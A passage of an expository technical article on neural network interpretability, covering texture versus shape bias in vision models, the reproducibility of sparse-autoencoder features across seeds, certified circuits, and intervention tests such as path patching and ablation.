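Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the source of the preference for texture. They first checked whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of large letters made of small copies of another letter, to name either the large letter or the small ones. Both networks learned to name the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones.

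Preparing the training images differently had a much larger effect. Training software usually crops a random region, sometimes as small as 8% of the picture. Such a crop can cut off a dog's outline but leave plenty of fur. When the researchers cropped the centre of each image instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. In another series, they distorted colours, added blur and noise, used larger random crops and trained for longer. Together these changes raised shape bias to 62.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Replacing the convolutions with local attention made little difference.

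Hermann and colleagues also found that texture-biased networks still represent shape. They trained simple linear classifiers to read the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from a network's activations. In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified texture with 80.9% accuracy and shape with 66.2%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Shape accuracy fell at the next step, where the network averages each feature over all positions. A late feature can therefore carry information about shape that has little effect on the final label.

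### Preference and dependence

A cue-conflict score measures a network's preference, meaning whether its answers follow shape or texture when the two disagree. It doesn't measure how much the network depends on either cue, which is the accuracy it loses on ordinary photographs when that cue is removed. A toy model shows how preference and dependence can differ.

Suppose the model adds a shape score and a texture score for each class and picks the class with the highest total. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape gives "cat" 3 points and the fur gives it 2. "Fox" always gets 2.5 points. In a cue-conflict image, elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat, so it gives "elephant" 4 points.

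| Image | Cat | Highest rival | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 3 + 2 = 5 | Fox, 2.5 | Cat |
| Texture removed | 3 | Fox, 2.5 | Cat |
| Shape removed | 2 | Fox, 2.5 | Fox |
| Cat shape with elephant skin | 3 | Elephant, 4 | Elephant |

Suppose 70 of 100 cue-conflict images are like the last row. In the other 30, the skin is less prominent and gives "elephant" only 2 points, so the model answers "cat". The model's shape bias is then 30%, and we would call it texture-biased. But if all its ordinary photographs are like the first row, removing texture doesn't reduce its accuracy, while removing shape makes every answer wrong.

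Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer puts the texture of a cue-conflict image, such as elephant skin, in the background as well as on the object. This favours texture in a network that adds up evidence from all positions. They also note that colours and bits of contour often come with the texture, and that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which might have nudged them towards shape.

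The shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right, which has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. In Hermann and colleagues' results, a ResNet-50 trained to detect how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. It chose the correct shape only slightly more often (14.2% of the time against 13.5%). Nearly all of the difference in shape bias came from its recognising texture less often (29.8% of the time against 48.2%).

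### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured dependence on each cue by disrupting it and recording how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories, most of which a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images.

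The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained. The first ResNet-50 had basic training, and the second was trained with a modern recipe that included more varied distortions of the training images.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
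| ResNet-50, modern | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias. If the network could recognise a dog from patches of fur alone, shuffling the small tiles should have barely reduced its accuracy, because most of the fur survives inside them.

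The size of the difference is less certain, because the two treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in place, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates straight seams between tiles. As a control, the researchers drew the seams from a shuffled image onto an intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% with the seams alone and 6.9% with shuffled tiles. The seams could account for nearly half of the drop in score, although drawing them also interrupts some contours.

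The results are also consistent with part of the texture hypothesis. A tile in the 6 by 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel windows fit entirely inside one tile. The grid would therefore break nearly all the patches used by a BagNet, which ignores arrangement beyond 33 pixels. So the large fall in the second column is evidence against a tally of fine textures, but not against a tally of small shapes such as beaks and eyes. In the 3 by 3 grid, about 44% of the windows stay intact, and the basic ResNet-50 kept 83.2% of its accuracy, so the claim that overall arrangement matters little still looks roughly right for this network.

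The balance also depends on the class and the task. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy with texture reduced and 24% with local shape disrupted. Texture therefore matters more when the network has to tell similar classes apart. Some classes, including zebra, spider's web and stone wall, depended unusually little on local shape, so texture may be enough to explain how a network recognises a zebra, though not a bicycle. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images lost a lot of accuracy without texture, and several trained on medical images lost a lot without colour.

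### Newer models

In Burgert and colleagues' table, the vision transformer's results are similar to those of the ResNet-50 with modern training, so training seems to matter more than architecture here. But modern recipes often cover parts of training images or paste in pieces of other images, so some of the improvement may come from training on images that look a bit like shuffled tiles. CLIP came closest to the human results.

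*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports that training with language shifted models towards shape on a small set of cue-conflict images, where standard vision encoders mostly followed texture. There is less evidence on models that answer questions in words, though Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which vision–language models were closer to people in their use of shape.

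Kim and colleagues built a cleaner test with 6,000 images from 20 classes. They chose ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as brain coral, and isolated the relevant cue in each. The model can answer with any ImageNet class, and its sensitivity to a cue is the average, across images, of 1 divided by the rank of the correct class. If the correct class ranks first for one image and fourth for another, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, almost perfectly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the original cue-conflict images. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models preferred shape. More accurate models tended to be more sensitive to both cues, so greater sensitivity to one need not mean less sensitivity to the other.

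The exact balance between shape and texture depends on which classes the researchers chose, since a set with textures that were easier to recognise would have produced a higher texture preference. The test measures what a model can recognise from one cue alone, so it doesn't show how much the model depends on that cue when both are present.

None of these tests isolates the arrangement of parts across a whole object. One way to do this is to mirror the top half of a silhouette or line drawing, which changes the overall shape but leaves most local features unchanged. In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) note that this greatly reduces people's accuracy but typically has little effect on networks.

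Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used a stricter method in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a model can't tell them apart by tallying what is inside each piece. A model gets credit only if it recognises both pictures. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed about once in 81 tries.

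ResNet-50 recognised both pictures in 16.7% of pairs, compared with 23.6% for a transformer trained on labels, 61.1% for DINOv2 and 77.8% for a SigLIP transformer. The SigLIP model was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the label-trained transformer. The best models came close to human performance. Training on stylised images greatly increases shape bias but barely changed this score, so a network can learn to ignore texture without learning to use the arrangement of parts.

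A high score is strong evidence that a model uses arrangement. A low score is harder to interpret. The pictures are generated paintings in black on grey, so a model trained only on ImageNet photographs might fail because it doesn't recognise paintings. The same doubt applies to the BagNets' scores of at most 5.5%, which Doshi and colleagues take as evidence that models can't solve the task from small details where pieces meet.

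They also looked for the layers where DINOv2 uses arrangement. When they let each patch in a middle block attend only to neighbours within one or two patches, the score fell sharply. When they blocked those neighbours and allowed only more distant patches, the score hardly changed. Early and late blocks mattered less. DINOv2 therefore seems to combine distant parts mainly through attention in its middle layers.

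A model may lose little accuracy after shuffling because it never uses overall shape, or because it can use shape but also has other cues. People did well on the anagrams, so they can use arrangement, but they also kept 96.5% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues shuffled the large tiles, presumably because a single tile often shows enough of an object to recognise it.

### What a link from "edge" to "dog" leaves out

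Suppose a feature for vertical edges is active in 14 of a transformer's 196 patches. These patches lie in a column along a dog's leg in one photograph and are scattered through its coat in another. The feature's average activation can be the same in both photographs, and the edges may contribute to "dog" each time. A graph that averages over patches, like some of the transformer circuits above, could then show the same link between the feature and "dog" whether the edges come from an outline or from fur.

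The intermediate features sometimes show whether a network relies on shape or texture, since a path through curves and a head outline is different from one through parting fur. But a label such as "dog face" doesn't specify whether the feature needs two eyes above a snout or responds to eyes and snouts anywhere. An explanation has to specify where the earlier features must be relative to one another, as the grids of weights do for InceptionV1's car detector. It also has to give the distance over which their arrangement matters, which may be a few dozen pixels for a basic ResNet-50 but can be most of the object for DINOv2. An explanation of DINOv2 therefore also has to include the attention steps that combine information from distant parts.

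Burgert and colleagues' tiles make this easy to check for a single feature. Someone could cut a photograph into smaller and smaller tiles, shuffle them, and record the activation of the "dog face" feature instead of the predicted class. The intact photograph with seams drawn on it would serve as a control. If the feature stays fully active when the tiles are too small to hold an eye and a snout together, then despite its label it doesn't depend on how the parts of a face are arranged.

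## Would a second analysis find the same hierarchy?

A second team explaining the "Granny Smith" label from scratch might train a new network, fit a new dictionary of features to the original network, look at other layers or start from other photographs. If any of these changes replaced "green" and "round" with different features, the original hierarchy would depend on choices that have little to do with how the network recognises apples. Many individual features recur, but SAE dictionaries depend heavily on their random starting weights, and a whole path through a hierarchy is probably much less repeatable than the features on it.

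### Another network

Training one architecture twice from different random weights leaves the neurons in a different order, so researchers have to work out which ones correspond. One way is to look for units in the two networks that respond to the same regions of the same images. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method of this kind, called Rosetta Neurons. Curve detectors appear in both convolutional networks and transformers, but one shared family of features doesn't show whether early layers agree more than late ones.

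Other measures compare whole layers. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), let *X* and *Y* hold two layers' activations on the same images, with one row per image and each neuron's average subtracted. The similarity is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other. It is 1 if the layers arrange the images in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale.

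Suppose one network has a neuron for green, *g*, and another for round, *r*, while a second network has the neurons (*g* + *r*)/√2 and (*g* − *r*)/√2. Because CKA ignores rotation, the score is exactly 1. But in the second network, one neuron responds equally to green things and round things, while the other is excited by green and inhibited by round. A high score therefore means that two layers carry similar information, but their neurons could still need different labels.

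Thasarathan and colleagues compared features more directly by training a single dictionary on three models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained on labelled images. At each training step, an encoder turns one model's activations into 6,144 shared features, and three decoders rebuild the activations of all three models from these features. The loss is the sum of the three errors, so training favours features that are useful for every model.

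The shared features include yellow, blue, curves, crosses, a texture like brown grass, and object parts. More than 1,000 were active about equally often in all three models. When a feature was active in DINOv2, it was also active in the other two models on the same patch 27% of the time. The figure was 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the label-trained transformer. For roughly the 100 most important features, it was between 50% and 80%. DINOv2 also had features of its own, such as lines that converge towards a vanishing point.

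This is good evidence that the three models have some concepts in common. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.63 between a feature's importance and how often all three models activate it together. Part of this correlation is automatic, because they measure importance using a feature's average activation, and a feature that is active more often tends to score higher on both measures. The researchers also analysed only the models' final layers. A "curve" feature in those layers shows that information about curves is still present, but not that the three models build curves from lines in the same way.

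### A second dictionary for the same network

A new SAE can learn different features even from the same network. Most of the detailed evidence comes from language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%.

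Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of an average SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a feature that is easy to label may not appear in another SAE.

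Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this feature by feature. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, another language model. With $e_i$ for the decoder direction of feature *i* in one SAE, and $e_j^{(k)}$ for that of feature *j* in the *k*th of the other *N* = 95, they estimated the chance that the feature reappears as

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

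The average was about 0.75, but relatively few features were near it. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The average isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoder directions to match.

The unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing them did less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. They were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A circuit that keeps only the most important features would therefore probably consist mostly of stable ones. But more training didn't eliminate the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8%.

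Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic labels for these features could still score well, but the features rarely recurred when the SAE was retrained. Retraining can therefore reveal a failure that someone checking only the labels would miss.

Their results by depth are less encouraging for explanations that start from early layers. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, features in early layers were generally less stable than those in later ones, although some Pythia models didn't follow this pattern. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in early layers than in middle ones. If the same were true of vision models, the edges and textures at the bottom of a hierarchy would be its least repeatable part. It is very uncertain whether the pattern carries over, because the early layers of a language model process words and parts of words.

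Unstable features are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the individual directions changed between runs but together covered much the same region of activation space. Suppose a layer represents the direction a curve faces as a point in a plane, and an SAE covers this plane with three features, 120 degrees apart. A second SAE might use the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees. The closest match for each original feature then has a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of them counts as recurring, yet both SAEs can describe every curve. The researchers tested this idea on artificial data, with 20 features in one plane and 80 spread throughout a 32-dimensional space. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 only about a quarter of the time.

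### Tying features to the data

Vision SAEs have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs on several vision models with four random seeds. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between the two dictionaries' directions *D* and *D′* under the best one-to-one pairing π of their *k* features:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} D_i \cdot D'_{\pi(i)}$$

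For an ordinary TopK SAE on DINOv2, the average similarity score was 0.54. Fel and colleagues suggest that, as a first approximation, half the concepts reappear when the seed changes and new ones replace the rest. But the average would also be 0.54 if every feature had a similarity of 0.54, and then none would pass a threshold of 0.7.

This low score also makes it harder to interpret comparisons between universal and ordinary SAEs. Thasarathan and colleagues found that only 23% to 38% of their universal features had a similarity above 0.5 with a matched feature in an SAE trained on one of the models alone. They suggest that universal training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But separately trained SAEs also differ from one another, so we need to know how much their features overlap before crediting universal training with the difference.

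To make dictionaries more stable, Fel and colleagues build each direction out of real activations. They first group the activations from all of ImageNet into 32,000 clusters and store the cluster centres as the rows of a matrix *C*. The dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The weights in each row of *W* are non-negative and add up to 1, so each row of *WC* is a weighted average of cluster centres. Training adjusts these weights and a small correction Λ but keeps the centres fixed. An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere, including far from any activation the model produces.

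The results for DINOv2, with 2,000 features, were:

| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Archetypal SAE with correction | 0.927 | 89.3% |
| Convex non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method | 0.933 | 55.5% |

The archetypal SAE is nearly as stable as the older method and reconstructs about as well as the ordinary SAE. That is a large improvement, but some of it may come from the starting point. The published pseudocode assigns the cluster centres to the features in order, so if the four runs used the same centres, their dictionaries started out identical. Repeating the clustering for each run would show how much of the stability remains without a shared starting point.

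The method also needs more computation and memory. It requires clustering the activations from about 1.28 million images before training the SAE. With 2,000 features, *W* has 64 million entries, whereas an ordinary dictionary for DINOv2's 768-dimensional activations has about 1.5 million.

A dictionary could be stable but wrong, for instance if every run made the same mistake. Fel and colleagues therefore tested their SAEs on collages of four objects, such as different gems, with one dictionary feature available for each type of object. They measured how accurately the best single feature indicated whether an object was present. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE scored 94% and the TopK SAE 81%. With 9 to 20 types of object, always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, so the TopK SAE did only modestly better than this baseline. This is evidence that the archetypal features are more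 accurate as well as more stable, at least for whole objects. Edges and textures are harder to test this way, because a collage of gems contains many of both and nobody has a list of them.

### Splitting and absorption

The hierarchy can also depend on the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier research on language models in which a larger SAE had several more specific features in place of one feature in a smaller SAE. This is called feature splitting. If it happened to a fur feature in a vision model, the links to later layers would change. Suppose "fur" contributes 4 to "dog" in a small dictionary, and a larger one replaces it with four features for fur at different angles, which contribute 1 each. A circuit that keeps only the three strongest features in each layer might include "fur" from the small dictionary but none of its replacements from the larger one.

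In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. They found no sign of absorption in their SAEs, although the available test may not suit those SAEs.

An invented example from vision shows how absorption could change a hierarchy without changing its features much. Let *l* be the direction for lines and *w* a perpendicular direction for whatever else distinguishes whiskers, both of length 1. On a patch with whiskers, the layer's activation is *l* + *w*. A dictionary containing *l* and *w* needs two active features to reconstruct this activation exactly. A dictionary containing *l* and (*l* + *w*)/√2 needs only (*l* + *w*)/√2, and SAE training encourages using fewer active features.

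A second analysis would count both features as recovered. The line feature has the same direction in both dictionaries, and the two whisker features have a cosine similarity of 0.71, just above the usual threshold. But the hierarchies differ. With the first dictionary, a graph for a cat can show the line feature contributing to a cat-face feature through the whisker feature. With the second, the line feature is inactive on the whiskers, so that link disappears. To find out whether two dictionaries give the same hierarchy, we therefore have to compare their directions, which features are active on the same photographs, and which links the analysis draws between them.

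Dictionary settings also affect early vision features, such as the double-curve feature that Gorton found in InceptionV1.

### One label in two layers

Hierarchies often use the same label in more than one layer. A researcher might use the same pictures to train one concept vector for "striped" in layer 3 and another in layer 9. Each vector separates striped pictures from random ones, but they may rely on different properties. If most of the striped pictures show zebras and tigers, the layer 3 vector might represent alternating light and dark bands, while the layer 9 vector might mostly represent animals.

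One way to check is to move the layer 3 activations $h_3$ a small step ε along the earlier vector $v_3$, run the layers in between (written *f* here), and measure the change along the later vector $v_9$:

$$\Delta = v_9 \cdot \left[f(h_3 + \varepsilon v_3) - f(h_3)\right]$$

Suppose layer 9 has one direction for banded patterns and a perpendicular one for animals. The step raises the pattern component by 1 and leaves the animal component unchanged. If $v_9$ points entirely along the pattern direction, Δ is 1. If its components are 0.2 along the pattern direction and 0.98 along the animal direction, Δ is 0.2. Both versions of $v_9$ might classify the training pictures perfectly, but in the second case a graph that joined the two "striped" concepts because they share a label would be misleading.

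Researchers can compare the directions of SAE features in neighbouring layers of the residual stream. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the GPT-2 features with a close match in the next layer were mostly those that also recurred across seeds. But matches between layers can come from the training setup. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They suspect that another study's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 depended on this shared seed.

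### Different example photographs

To find a circuit for "African crocodile", a researcher has to choose some photographs of crocodiles, and other photographs might give a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the set of photographs. It uses randomised smoothing, which runs a method many times on randomly altered inputs and keeps only the results that nearly always agree.

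For each class, they start with 50 photographs and make 1,000 random subsets, deleting each photograph with probability 0.6, so a subset has 20 photographs on average. They run an ordinary circuit-finding method on every subset and count how often it selects each neuron. A neuron goes into the certified circuit if the method selects it more than 95% of the time, and stays out if the method rejects it more than 95% of the time. Otherwise they abstain, which also leaves the neuron out. A statistical test accounts for the limited number of subsets.

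The guarantee follows from a simple argument. Suppose someone replaces one of the 50 photographs. In 60% of the subsets, random deletion would have removed that photograph anyway, so the replacement can affect at most 40% of them. A neuron that the method originally selected in 95% of subsets must still be selected in at least 55%, which is a majority. More generally, if *p* is the probability of deletion and τ is the required level of agreement, the majority can't change as long as the number of added, removed or replaced photographs is no more than

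$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the value before rounding down is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph.

According to the paper's theorem, each certified decision stays the same after such a change, with 99.9% confidence. But the proof establishes only that the majority stays the same. If agreement on a neuron fell from 95% to 55%, a second researcher who also required 95% would abstain and leave that neuron out. So the guarantee rules out a switch from "in" to "out", but apparently not from "in" to "abstain".

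In practice, the circuits were very stable when the photographs stayed the same. Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure 40 times with new random deletions, and on average two runs shared 97.3% of the neurons that appeared in either. Guarantees against larger changes need more photographs. To cover 59 changes at the same level of agreement, the method has to delete each photograph with probability 0.99, which leaves an average of half a photograph out of 50. This stronger version worked well with 1,000 photographs per class. The extra computation is small because the researchers store each photograph's scores and reuse them. A thousand runs took 2.4 seconds, and a single run took one second.

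The certified circuits were also smaller. In ResNet-101, the best ones kept 34% of the neurons and classified 95% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while the best ordinary circuits kept 70% and classified 83% correctly. In a vision transformer, the difference in accuracy was at most about two percentage points. However, the researchers tested each circuit only on its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. On ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside the network's list of classes, the certified circuits gave the expected label 98% of the time. Some of the high accuracy therefore probably comes from a bias towards the circuit's own class.

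A stable neuron can also detect the wrong thing. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces, and the method abstained on many that responded to hands and wrists. This result is sensible, but it probably depends on having enough photographs without hands or wrists. If nearly every photograph of a freight car had graffiti on it, graffiti neurons would probably win the vote in nearly every subset and enter the certified circuit.

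The most important limit for hierarchies is that Anani and colleagues certify the neurons in their vision circuits but not the links. They include every link in the network between two certified neurons, without voting on any of them. Their method can certify links, and they do this for GPT-2. But Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing Through Circuits* that most research on circuits in vision models has selected neurons, channels or features rather than the links between them.

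The sparse-feature circuits in transformers include scores for the links, but they also depend on which photograph is used. Even for photographs of the same class, the circuits overlapped less in early layers than in late ones.

### How often would a whole path recur?

Suppose a path has four features, from a colour or line up to an object, and a second analysis recovers each one with probability 0.8. If these events are independent, it recovers all four with probability

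$$0.8^4 = 0.4096$$

or about 41% of the time. A study could therefore report that 80% of its features are stable when most of its four-step explanations are not.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption, with each feature recovered 80% of the time | Whole path recurs |
|---|---|
| Features recur independently | 41% |
| An analysis recovers either all four features or none | 80% |
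| An analysis never misses more than one of the four | 20% |
| Features are independent, and each of the three links also recurs 90% of the time | 30% |
| Features are independent, but each level has two that would serve equally well | 85% |

The criterion in the last row is probably too loose for most explanations, since "green" and "leaf texture" might both support an apple feature, but a reader would learn different things from each. It does fit cases like the rotated curve features, where two dictionaries represent the same information with different directions.

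The results from GPT-2 also suggest that some features are more likely to recur than others. In an extreme case, 80% of features would recur in every analysis and 20% never would. A path of four randomly chosen features would still have a 41% chance of containing only features that recur, but the same paths would recur every time and the rest never would. Paths in a published circuit might recur more often than this, because researchers choose important features, which tend to be more stable.

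Retraining the dictionary several times would help separate these cases. If each feature recurred independently with probability 0.8, only about 1% of paths would survive all five new dictionaries. If most of the paths that survived the first new dictionary also survived the next four, we could be fairly confident that they don't depend on the random seed.

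## How is a link between two features tested by intervention?

To test whether a network uses the path between two features, researchers change the earlier feature and measure what happens to the later one. This test is needed because a path can appear every time the network is retrained and still go unused. The result depends on how much of the network they hold fixed and on what they put in place of the earlier feature's activation. Most of these methods come from research on language models, and they are harder to apply to images.

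### From correlation to prediction

Suppose a graph contains a link from a fur feature in layer 3 to a dog feature in layer 7. Researchers could support the link with several kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Test | A positive result | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Both features are active on the same images | Dogs may activate each one by a separate route |
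| Gradient attribution | A tiny increase in fur would raise the dog feature | Removing fur altogether may have a different effect |
| Ablating the earlier feature | The dog feature falls without fur | Fur may act only through some feature in between |
| Patching along the link | The dog feature falls when only its direct input from fur changes | The link may matter little next to other inputs |
| Keeping only the circuit | The dog feature still responds with everything else ablated | The network may have other routes that work as well |
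| Predicting a new intervention | The explanation correctly predicts a result that nobody used to build it | A different explanation may predict the same result |

The order is only rough. For example, when only the circuit is kept, all its links are tested together, so the circuit can do well even if one of them is wrong.

Ablating the fur feature changes its input to every later feature. Suppose the dog feature gets an input of 1 directly from fur and 3 from a dog-face feature, whose contribution drops to 1 without fur. Ablating fur lowers the dog feature's input by 3, but only 1 of that drop comes through the direct link.

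Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate such effects. They studied how GPT-2 small, a language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In its simplest form, path patching changes what one later component *t* receives from one earlier component *s*:

$$\text{in}'_t = \text{in}_t - r_s(x) + r_s(x')$$

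Here $r_s(x)$ is what *s* contributes on the original input *x*, and *x′* is a contrasting input. Every other component still receives $r_s(x)$. In the example, replacing fur's contribution with zero lowers the dog feature by 1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that this method can also show whether a first component acts through a second, or acts directly while the second only amplifies its signal. Ordinary ablation can give the same result in both cases.

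Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction from their circuit, which finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other one. An extra sentence that repeats the other name should therefore confuse GPT-2. It then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence instead repeated the name that already occurred twice, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length wasn't the cause. They concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand was a more demanding test, because the researchers had to specify every weight.

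New inputs can also show that a circuit works only on the examples researchers used to find it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one GPT-2 circuit had a faithfulness score of only 0.07 on the type of sentence used to find it, and −0.62 on sentences with a third person.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

An earlier feature is necessary for a later one if the later one fails without it. It is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the later one back. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that necessity and sufficiency require different experiments. To test necessity, researchers run the model on the original input and replace the earlier feature's activation with the one from a contrasting input. To test sufficiency, they run the model on the contrasting input and insert the earlier feature's activation from the original run.

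Using both ablation and insertion can reveal how a unit combines its inputs. In the first section, we couldn't tell by ablating green whether the toy unit max(0, *g* + *r* − *b*) needs both green and round (*b* = 1.5) or only one of them (*b* = 0.5). We can find out by running the unit on a red brick, which is neither green nor round, and inserting the apple's green activation. The output stays at 0 if the unit needs both and rises to 0.5 if it needs only one.

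Sufficiency is easier to establish for late features than for early ones. A cat-face feature's activation already reflects the whiskers, fur and lines that led to it, so inserting that activation while the model processes a picture of a car might be enough to produce "cat". This wouldn't mean that the earlier features were unimportant.

Wang and colleagues extended these ideas to whole circuits. Let *F*(*M*) be the full model's average score on the task, and *F*(*C*) its score with everything outside the circuit *C* ablated. The circuit is faithful if

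$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For their circuit, the difference was 0.46 and the full model scored 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the score.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a network recognises dogs by fur or by faces, and either is enough. A circuit with only the fur route is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, which means that the difference

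$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small whichever part *K* of the circuit they remove from both the circuit and the model. If *K* is the whole fur route, the circuit scores 0, but the model still recognises dogs by their faces. The large difference reveals the missing route.

This problem occurred in GPT-2. Each attention step has several attention heads, which work in parallel with their own weights. Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, but the score fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The final circuit has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million possible choices of *K*, so they could test only a sample. Random choices gave small differences, but a search for large ones found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*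 (2024) uses a test that takes less computation. It measures how well the rest of the model does the task without the circuit. If the rest still does well, the circuit is incomplete.

An intervention can pass tests of necessity and sufficiency and still damage much else. It is specific if it has the effects the explanation predicts and leaves unrelated features and classes alone. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, tested this with composite images that each show two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. They trained InceptionV1 to name both objects and looked for a circuit for each one. To break a circuit, they set its neurons in one layer to zero and let the change reach only its neurons in the next layer, by restoring all the other neurons in that next layer to their original values.

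Accuracy fell on classes that included the object and rose slightly on the others. When the researchers broke the sports-car circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it was about equally likely to choose any of the classes with a loafer. These results are good evidence of specificity, much better than a fall in accuracy on one class. But the circuits covered only the last three layers, so the experiment tests how the network combines objects rather than how it builds them from edges.

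### What replaces the earlier activation?

The simplest ablation sets an activation to zero, but Wang and colleagues call zero an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a feature's average activation as a kind of constant, which zeroing also removes. Replacing the activation with its average keeps that constant and removes only what varies between inputs.

The average depends on which inputs researchers include. Every sentence in Wang and colleagues' task repeats a name, and an average over those sentences would have kept information about the repetition, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. Similarly, the average of a fur feature over photographs of dogs is still high. The residual replacement model uses the median instead of the mean, and the median is zero for any feature that is inactive on more than half of the images.

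An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A bicycle feature computes max(0, *s* − 1), where *s* is the activation of a line feature. On one photograph *s* is 3, so the bicycle feature's activation is 2.

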